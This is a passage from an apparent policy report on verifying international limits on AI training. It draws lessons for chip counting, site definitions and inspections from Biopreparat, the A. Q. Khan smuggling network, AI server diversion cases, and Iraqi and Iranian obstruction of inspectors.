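Even a true answer about a data centre's purpose can soon be out of date. The Soviets would have had to rebuild the Krasnoyarsk radar to point it in another direction, where American satellites could see the work. But the operator of a general-purpose cluster can switch from customers' work to a training run by loading different software. The chips, cables and cooling stay where they are, and total power use may hardly change.

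How often inspectors would have to check depends on the limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors who checked monthly would have several chances to notice a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could start and finish between daily inspections. Under a limit that low, inspectors would need continuous records from every large cluster, even if its owner had been honest so far.

An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting what a site can do, as the ABM Treaty did by limiting where radars could be built and which way they could face. If a data centre's declared purpose is serving customers, for example, the parties could forbid fast links between more than a set number of its chips. To convert the site for a large training run, its owner would then have to install new switches and cables. That would take time, and inspectors could find the new equipment. Owners would lose some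 of the flexibility that makes general-purpose clusters profitable, and the rule would lose its value if developers learned to train large models over slow links.

Drafters should also avoid exempting data centres for their purpose alone. The Soviets could defend their radar for six years partly because the treaty allowed space-tracking radars without defining them. An exemption for "scientific computing" would be even easier to exploit, since a cluster can do real science for most of the year and prohibited work for the rest. A safer exemption would specify the permitted chips, the size of the network and the records the owner must keep, all of which inspectors could check without having to establish the owner's intent.

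## Finding a forbidden program inside a legitimate industry: Biopreparat

American analysts could judge the Krasnoyarsk radar by its shape and the direction it faced. Outsiders have a much harder time telling what a microbiology institute is for, because developing vaccines and developing weapons require similar laboratories and skills. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme partly through such institutes, and continued it for about two decades after signing the treaty that banned it.

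Britain's draft of that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, banned research and provided for inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The final text also allowed defensive research, so an inspector who found a dangerous microbe in a laboratory would still have had to work out what it was for.

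### A pharmaceutical agency with a military purpose

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two government edicts. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical body that began work in 1973 or 1974. The second, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The interest in civilian biotechnology was genuine. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetics, where their country had fallen behind, and Zilinskas argues that they got it by offering the armed forces better weapons.

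Biopreparat had about forty research and production facilities. At its height it employed more than 30,000 people, according to *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2022). Other institutes in the biological weapons programme belonged to the ministries of defence, health and agriculture. A directorate of the General Staff ran the military part, and the commission that supervised all Soviet weapons development oversaw the whole programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was also an army colonel. The British inspector David Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of the programme in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). In his view, it gave the programme respectability and passed expertise and technology to the military.

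According to a University of Maryland (2019) slide presentation, each institute had cover stories, called legends, for different audiences. The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of its work was civilian. Staff with more access were told the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the work was for weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

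The 15 percent figure is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* says about half the staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they classify vaccines and other defensive research, which was both real science and a cover story.

People without clearance could still work out what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to understand it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute, which controlled documents and all communications. Its officers told staff that the United States was running its own secret programme. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but left out the articles containing the ban, and Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told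 them about the ban.

Some Soviet officials may have believed the story that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. The United States had publicly given up these weapons in 1969, but until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that work continued in secret. Leitenberg found no sign that this deception influenced the Soviet decision.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

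In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Rumours of a military accident reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. The analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city.

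The meat story was hard to disprove from abroad. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and livestock had died of it that spring. The authorities had put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned such meat at checkpoints. When the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review its evidence, he doubted that an accident was the cause. In 1988, Soviet doctors came to the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases and attributed all 64 deaths to eating infected meat. Meselson found the account plausible and told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported it. But the Soviets had chosen the evidence, and no independent scientist had yet been to Sverdlovsk.

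Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, with a team that included Russian scientists. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt the list of cases from sources including gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and survivors, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

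The team then worked out where 66 of the patients, living and dead, had been during the day in the first week of April; these were all the patients it could place. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along this line on Monday 2 April and rarely did so again that month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began that Monday.

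This evidence established that anthrax had escaped from the compound, but not what the compound was doing. The team estimated that the release was small enough that the compound could have been doing permitted defensive research. American analysts thought the release was much larger. They had been right about the source since 1980, but had wrongly attributed the later deaths to infected meat because they did not know that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause illness.

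### A defector, four visits and an admission

By the mid-1980s, Kelly writes, Britain and the United States had a lot of intelligence on the Soviet programme, but it did not get their leaders' attention. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, blames "nuclear blindness", Western officials' assumption that only nuclear weapons threatened them. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and could describe the organisation from the inside. Davis, who was working for British defence intelligence at the time, helped to question him.

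The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Soviet papers in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that the Foreign Ministry had suggested in January telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk, but backed down when the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials. They also show that the day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading memo about the programme. In June, Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher that some facilities apparently worked in this field, "but not quite in this direction", according to slides from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). In August, the foreign minister denied that the country had biological weapons.

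An AI inspectorate could also face diplomats whose own armed forces have misled them. A foreign ministry's sincere denial would then be weak evidence, and inspectors would need to question the people who run the laboratories and data centres.

Gorbachev did invite the two governments to visit Biopreparat. They negotiated for months over details such as which sites they would see, and the institutes used the time to clean up and prepare their cover stories. In January 1991, inspectors went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories. At Koltsovo, the home of Vector, technicians admitted to research on a dangerous virus, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, staff said suspicious test chambers were for agricultural projects.

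Alibek took part in the visits on the Soviet side and defected to the United States in 1992. Kelly reports that Alibek confirmed the deception and knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that the Soviet Union had stockpiled weapons for use against the United States and its allies.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas based *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, Communist Party papers and declassified Western documents. They found no evidence for the widely reported claim that the Soviets had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The weapons they could document could not have reached any part of the United States beyond Alaska. According to the University of Maryland slides, no such missile appears in the records of Alibek's debriefings either.

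Their history is the better guide to this question because it compares many witnesses. But it has a gap where the evidence matters most, because the military archives are still closed and Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. They learned much of what they knew about military plans by talking to military colleagues. Alibek is therefore a strong witness to what happened inside Biopreparat, but a weaker one to what the armed forces meant to do with the results.

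Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, became leader of independent Russia at the end of 1991. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were true, and that May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. He also ordered an end to the programme but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

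### Why the trilateral inspections failed

In September 1992, after defectors provided more information, Russia signed a joint statement with Britain and the United States, agreeing to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. Kelly reports that the inquiry's Russian members watched while British and American observers asked the questions. The Russians then concluded that nothing improper was happening at the institute.

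Inspectors visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the inspectors. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the inspectors gave up a visit somewhere else. At three of the sites, the inspectors still found features that suggested past weapons work, such as much stricter containment than the current work required, but they found no conclusive proof.

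Russia had insisted on return visits from the start, and its teams went to three American sites and one British one in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Davis thinks accepting reciprocity wrecked the process, because the Russians could ask to see places they knew the Americans would refuse to open and then accuse them of hiding something. Kelly agrees that reciprocity drew attention away from Russia, but adds that it kept the visits going.

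The talks ended in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister went unanswered. Inspectors never saw the military laboratories, which were still closed when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014.

The visits also affected the convention itself, whose members had been negotiating a verification protocol since 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly, in Kelly's view, because the Pfizer visits had angered the American drug industry. That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate (Rissanen, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, 2002). UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (2022) notes that 21 years had passed since the negotiations ended without agreement.

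The prospect of inspections had some effect on Soviet leaders. In November 1986, the Politburo discussed destroying its biological stockpiles because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. But the armed forces repeatedly delayed the destruction, and advanced research continued.

### Where AI resembles biotechnology

Like Biopreparat, an AI company employs the same kinds of people for lawful work that a forbidden project would need. But large training runs depend on scarce chips that inspectors could count, whereas biologists do not depend on any comparable material. Inspectors with a good account of the chips could detect a forbidden run without judging anyone's intentions.

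Research into better training methods is much closer to the Soviet case. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban a lot of it, because better methods allow a cheat to do more with fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help to enforce such a ban. The paper cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable, and the draft would allow twice as many chips in one place without monitoring.

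A covert project would probably need more than eight chips, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. It might use a declared data centre for the bigger tests. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. This would not expose a project that had enough hidden chips.

Disputes like the one over neighbouring buildings in Russia would arise at data centres, where several companies often rent space under one roof. An agreement should define a site by its outer fence, not by who owns or rents each part. Companies would also resist inspection, as Pfizer did. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure the company showed the system all its code and could not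 deceive it.

Reciprocal inspections should be easier to arrange for AI. The trilateral visits were lopsided because only one side had a programme to hide, whereas the United States and China each have a large AI industry that the other would want to inspect. They could agree on equal numbers of visits before either had accused the other of anything.

### Watching the researchers

Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An inspectorate could keep a list that long, and intelligence agencies could look for anyone on it who seems to have disappeared.

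One sign of a hidden program would be a group of specialists leaving different employers for the same obscure institute. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring. But a ban on the specialists' research would also make thousands of people change jobs, so staff movements would probably mean little for the first year or two. Governments would need to record who worked where before the agreement began.

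Gaps in publication are weaker evidence, because law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on forbidden subjects, and AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. A gap would be more suspicious if the researcher also had no visible new job. The IAEA reads scientific journals for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the same practice could catch researchers who openly defy a ban.

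Interviews could test such suspicions. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff, and suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent abuse. But at Koltsovo the technicians were more candid than the officials above them, which suggests that government oversight could discourage researchers from speaking freely. A neutral observer could protect the researcher without reporting to the government under suspicion.

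Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. The paper recommends anonymous channels, rewards and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. One model is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties regulators collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Pasechnik and Alibek had far less encouragement to come forward. A later section compares how long defectors in several countries took to do so.

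### Could AI researchers keep a secret like this?

Biopreparat could keep a secret among 30,000 people because many knew only part of it, and those who guessed the rest lived in a country that controlled their communications and rarely let them leave. AI researchers are more mobile, and many have worked abroad or have friends at rival companies. Secrecy on Biopreparat's scale therefore seems unlikely, especially in a democracy.

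But a covert AI project would not need to be that large. A few hundred researchers might be enough, and an authoritarian government could keep them at a closed site. Managers could also give them a cover story, such as that the project had a licence, or that it was a defence against a rival's secret programme, which is what the KGB told Soviet biologists.

The parties could make such stories easier to check by publishing a register of every licensed project, with a contact at the inspectorate. Researchers whose project was missing would then know that something was wrong. The treaty could also require each government to teach its researchers the rules, which the Soviet Union avoided doing. Scher adds that national leaders should declare publicly that secret AI development is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it.

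All these measures depend on the work needing people. AI companies are already automating their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A government could then run a covert project with very few people who might reveal it, and inspectors would have to rely even more on finding its chips.

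## Tracing purchases: the A. Q. Khan network

A covert AI project needs chips, which somebody has to buy or make, so verifiers can look for the purchases as well as the building that houses the chips. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran the best-known network of secret nuclear purchases and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya between 1987 and 2003. Several of his suppliers worked in countries that had promised to control such exports.

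### From buyer to seller

In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, saw sensitive documents at Khan's home and warned that Khan was a spy. Nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job. Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers.

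Pakistan urgently wanted a bomb after India's nuclear test in May 1974, and Khan used his European contacts as middlemen to buy equipment for an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Some of them had known him since his time in the Netherlands, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). The report relies heavily on the questioning of B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who managed much of Khan's later trade.

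Khan began selling in 1987, when Iranian officials met his associates in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Iran struggled to buy the parts by itself, openDemocracy reports, and in 1993 it returned to buy centrifuges, which became the basis of its programme at Natanz. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, put the early deliveries at 500 centrifuges, some discarded by Pakistan's programme. Together these could have enriched only enough uranium for about a quarter of a bomb a year. North Korea probably received designs, a few sample centrifuges and a list of possible suppliers.

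Libya was the most ambitious customer. Khan had offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the official he met thought the project was too demanding for the country. Starting in 2000, Libya ordered 5,000 advanced centrifuges and then raised the order to 10,000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). A finished plant of that size could have produced enough uranium for about ten bombs a year.

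### How the parts reached Libya

Each centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. It spread the work across companies in many countries, and the IAEA later traced suppliers in 13 of them. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from European components. A South African company built the equipment for feeding uranium gas into the machines and drawing it out.

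The best-documented workshop is Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told SCOPE he needed parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. Tinner took back the drawings whenever a part was finished and told staff he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm, in grades that no export control covered. It made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

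The Malaysian police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts were for centrifuges. The police had an interest in clearing SCOPE, a Malaysian company, and argued at length in their report that it broke no law. But the experts' uncertainty is believable, because oil and water-treatment companies use similar parts.

Suppliers typically sent their goods to Dubai with a certificate that named a false end user, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. Dubai's free zone imposed few meaningful checks on goods passing through. Tahir's computer business in Dubai served as a front. A buyer could avoid needing a licence by asking for goods with specifications just below the control limit.

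South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. Their membership made matters worse, because other members sold to South African and Turkish companies with almost no checks on what the goods were for. Neither government enforced its own controls properly.

### How governments broke the network

Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran. A few years later, IAEA inspectors discovered that Khan had offered centrifuges and bomb designs to Iraq in 1990. The Iraqis had suspected a trap and asked for a sample first. Albright and Hinderstein blame the long delay on Pakistani governments, which denied everything and blocked investigations, and on the United States, which too often put other priorities first.

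American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) said that American and British officers had followed its members, recorded their conversations and identified its "money men". They tracked a shipment of SCOPE's parts to Dubai and watched workers load it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed five containers that the ship's manifest listed as used machine parts.

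This was the fourth shipment from SCOPE, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. The BBC China also carried centrifuge parts from Turkey, which the officials missed and which went on to Libya. Tahir told the police that he sent another Turkish consignment through Dubai two weeks later and that it arrived without trouble. Even with the network under close surveillance, governments stopped only part of one cargo.

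Libya was already talking to Britain and the United States about ending its weapons programmes when they confronted it with the seized parts. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear programme. It handed over equipment and documents, including designs for a nuclear weapon. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

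Pakistan arrested Khan in early 2004. He confessed to selling to Libya, Iran and North Korea and received a conditional pardon. He said he had acted without the government's knowledge, which many experts doubt. Pakistan let the IAEA put written questions to him but allowed no outsider to interview him.

News of the seizure came out too early for investigators elsewhere, and Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that some members of the network destroyed evidence. Libya's account to the IAEA left out its pre-1995 dealings with Khan, and the agency learned of them only in 2007, from members of the network. Inspectors who catch a state with smuggled chips should therefore question the sellers too, even if the buyer seems to be cooperating.

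### New rules after 2004

In April 2004, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to maintain effective export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state actors, such as smugglers and terrorists, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution applied to countries like Malaysia that were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Albright and Hinderstein expected uneven results, because some developing countries resented duties they had not negotiated and many would need help to draft and enforce the laws. They favoured going further, with a treaty under which an international body would check each country's reports of sensitive exports.

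The Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed that all its members should adopt a catch-all rule, which lets a government block an item that is not on any control list if it might be for a nuclear weapon. To intercept shipments, the United States and ten other countries had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments share intelligence and search suspect ships and aircraft. The initiative has no organisation of its own, and it depends heavily on good intelligence, as the missed Turkish parts showed.

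A resolution modelled on Security Council Resolution 1540 would suit AI chips. The United States and China could not bind Singapore or Malaysia through a treaty between themselves, but they could support a Security Council resolution that required every country to control chip exports. Under such a resolution, countries should tell one another about the sales they approve as well as those they refuse. Nuclear suppliers have traditionally shared only their refusals, but approvals matter more for chips because smugglers usually get chips through approved sales.

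### Parts that workshops can make and chips that they can't

Export controls failed against Khan mainly because ordinary workshops could make many of the parts. The network took its designs to countries with capable machine shops and weak laws, and the shop owners often did not know what they were making. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's library of designs and manuals the key to its success. The IAEA found that much of this material was in electronic form, which made it easy to copy.

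Some parts were still too difficult to make. The South African company tried and failed to make the fast-spinning steel rotors. Libya never received any rotating parts for its 10,000 advanced machines, so it could not have run any of them.

Every stage of making an AI chip is at least as hard as making centrifuge rotors was. A smuggler with the complete design of an H100 could not have it made in a workshop. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and the memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates this step too, with no alternative of similar scale or quality.

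Inspectors can compare counts from the separate companies. Each H100 has five working stacks of memory. If memory makers had sold five million stacks for H100s and inspectors could find only 900,000 of the chips, they would know to look for up to 100,000 more. The figures would never match exactly, because some units fail during packaging. But a government that wanted to hide chips at the factory would need several companies, in more than one country, to falsify their books in the same way.

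Inspectors would also have to trace chipmaking machines, to keep anyone from opening a new factory outside the system. In February 2026, the US government fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending $126 million of this equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026).

Chips become much harder to control once they leave the factory. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble its plant, which gave other governments time to intervene. A server full of AI chips can run as soon as it has power, cooling and a network connection. Smugglers also don't need to have chips made to order, because companies sell millions of them for lawful use.

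Interdiction is less effective against chips for the same reason. A centrifuge is useless without its rotor, so stopping one type of part can hold up a whole plant. But if customs officers seize half of a chip shipment, the buyer can still train a model with the other half.

### Servers for a false customer

A recent American prosecution involves several of the Khan network's methods. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and signed papers stating that it would use them itself, and that a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

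The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, that sum would buy about 16,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. These figures are rough, since some servers may have held newer and more expensive chips.

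The server maker sent auditors to its customer in August 2025. By then the real servers had gone, and the auditors saw some of the thousands of non-working replicas that the defendants had allegedly placed in warehouses. Some of the same replicas were in place when a US Commerce Department officer came that December. Surveillance cameras had filmed one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker transferring serial-number stickers to the replicas. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

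The replicas show that inspectors can't rely on serial-number stickers. They should choose servers at random, switch them on and read each chip's identity electronically.

Unopened boxes of AI chips are a warning sign, because the chips lose value quickly and an honest buyer wants to use them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He said Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore importer, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still boxed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). An agreement could give owners a few weeks to install new chips and require them to store any uninstalled chips under seal.

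Checks before delivery can work too. In another case, a chip manufacturer could not confirm that the supposed Thai user of 600 servers was genuine, and the sale fell through. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the same buyer tried again two months later in the name of a second Thai company. A shared register of refused buyers, listing the people behind each company, would make such second attempts harder.

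*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that could prove their location from a distance. The chip would answer a signed query from a server at a known place. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. A cheat can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method. Inspectors could start visiting and counting chips immediately.

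### Finding buyers in trade data

Khan's network left plenty of paperwork. *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010) reproduces records of the aluminium sold for the centrifuges. But these were lawful sales of a common metal, so an analyst would have needed some other reason to look at them.

Computers have since made it easier to search such records in bulk. In a two-year pilot, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and C4ADS applied machine learning to public trade data to look for risky nuclear purchases. From more than four million records, the software picked out 50 new leads, few enough for analysts to review by hand. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities the project had identified to an export control list, according to the Nuclear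 Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise*. But the summary of results doesn't estimate how many smugglers the software missed, so finding no leads would be weak evidence that a country was complying.

Trade data should work better for tracing chips than for tracing centrifuge parts. Chips are easier to recognise than pieces of aluminium, and large purchases stand out because of their value. Analysts can also compare what a company buys with what it could use, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth media. A buyer of 80,000 H100s needs around 80 megawatts to run them, so a supplier could ask for the data centre's address and proof of its power supply before shipping.

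Tracing purchases through trade data works less well for small or falsely labeled shipments. A thousand H100s, enough to exceed the lowest proposed limit, fit in 125 servers, which a smuggler can declare to customs as something else. Trade data would therefore be most useful for finding the resellers who handled chips before an agreement, including some of the roughly one million chips with no known owner. For new chips, factory records and inspections of running servers would be far more reliable.

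### Chips made in China

None of these export records would cover a chip that a Chinese company makes and sells in China. The Huawei site at Horinger alone, which uses only Huawei's own chips, has about as much computing power as the $2.5 billion of diverted servers could have provided.

Inspectors would have to count these chips at the factory. China could not easily hide the factories, but it would have to let inspectors in. The closest precedent is the monitoring of missile plants under the INF Treaty. At a chip factory, inspectors would need to see both the chips leaving and the tests that separate working chips from defective ones. Otherwise the owner could report good chips as scrap and remove them.

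Past production is a bigger problem, because nobody from outside China has been counting chips in the factories. Inspectors could use imports of chipmaking machines and memory to estimate an upper limit on what the factories made. That limit will become less useful as Chinese companies make more of the machines and memory themselves.

American export controls can make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, as Scher and Thiergart point out. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, whose chips will not appear in Western sales records. If the American and Chinese governments expect to negotiate a limit, they would do well to agree early that their chipmakers will keep complete production records, which inspectors could examine once an agreement took effect.

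## Getting inspectors in: refusal, delay and withdrawal

Production records help inspectors only if inspectors can enter the factories and data centres that the records describe. Governments have obstructed inspectors in increasingly severe ways, by delaying them at the gate, closing certain kinds of site, removing their cameras, expelling them and finally leaving the treaty. The milder methods can be very useful to a cheating state because other governments rarely agree that a locked gate or a missing camera justifies a crisis.

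### Iraq closes its doors, 1991–98

In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib for three days, and by the time the team got in, the enrichment equipment was gone. It included magnets weighing many tonnes, which Iraq could move out only by road, and the same team then found it on trucks near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the convoy, but the inspectors still photographed it.

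That September, a team led by David Kay searched offices in Baghdad for the programme's records. At one building, Iraqi officials seized the papers the inspectors had collected and returned only some. At another building the next day, the inspectors refused to hand over what they had found, and the Iraqis would not let them leave with it. The 44 inspectors lived in the car park for four days before Iraq let them go with the documents, which described work on the design of a nuclear weapon.

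The inspectors already had the papers when that standoff began, but they had none when another began in July 1992. UNSCOM believed that the Ministry of Agriculture held weapons archives, but Iraq kept the inspectors outside for more than two weeks. They got in only after other governments threatened to act, and they found nothing relevant. By then nobody could tell whether UNSCOM's information had been wrong or Iraq had moved the files.

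By 1996, UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq hid things, which led it to the security units around Saddam Hussein. Iraq turned the inspectors away, and that June UNSCOM's chairman accepted a compromise. If Iraq called a site "sensitive", only a few inspectors, normally four, could enter, and only after a senior Iraqi official arrived. Until then, Iraq had to stop all movement at the site. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one such site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning papers and dumping the ashes in a river.

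Iraq barred inspectors from Saddam's palaces until February 1998, when UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated visits to eight "presidential sites" with diplomats as escorts. The visits began a month later, which gave Iraq weeks to clear the sites. At those outside Baghdad, inspectors found largely empty buildings with no documents or computers.

Iraq stopped all work with UNSCOM at the end of October 1998 and relented two weeks later under threat of air strikes. In December, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew the inspectors hours before American and British bombing began. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, though it had not expelled them.

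### Spying through the inspectors

In 1996, UNSCOM began intercepting the radio messages of Iraqi security units to learn how they cleared sites ahead of inspections. It had to borrow equipment and analysts from the United States and other governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this operation for its own purposes. In March, they reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment, without telling UNSCOM, in the radio network that carried pictures from its cameras.

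Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the disclosures gave it evidence. The inspectors had already left by then, but the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. Many of UNSCOM's experts had been on loan from governments that paid their salaries, whereas UNMOVIC's staff worked for the UN. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but gave them nothing in return.

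An AI inspectorate could adopt the same one-way rule. It should also let the host examine every instrument before installation, because a power meter or network monitor inside a rival's data centre would be a good place to hide a listening device.

### Iran removes the cameras

Iran cut back inspectors' access over several years. In February 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred the IAEA from the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency's cameras kept running for a time, but Iran withheld the recordings. That September, Iran agreed to restore access and then kept inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj, as The Jerusalem Post recounts. In June 2022, during another dispute with the IAEA's Board, Iran removed 27 cameras.

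These steps broke what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an uninterrupted record from cameras, seals and documents showing that nothing has changed since the last count. Putting the cameras back does not restore it, because they cannot show what happened while they were gone. In June 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not give any information on how many centrifuges Iran had.

After a break in monitoring at a data centre, inspectors could recount the chips and compare their identities with factory records, but they could not go back and count the calculations the chips had done during the break.

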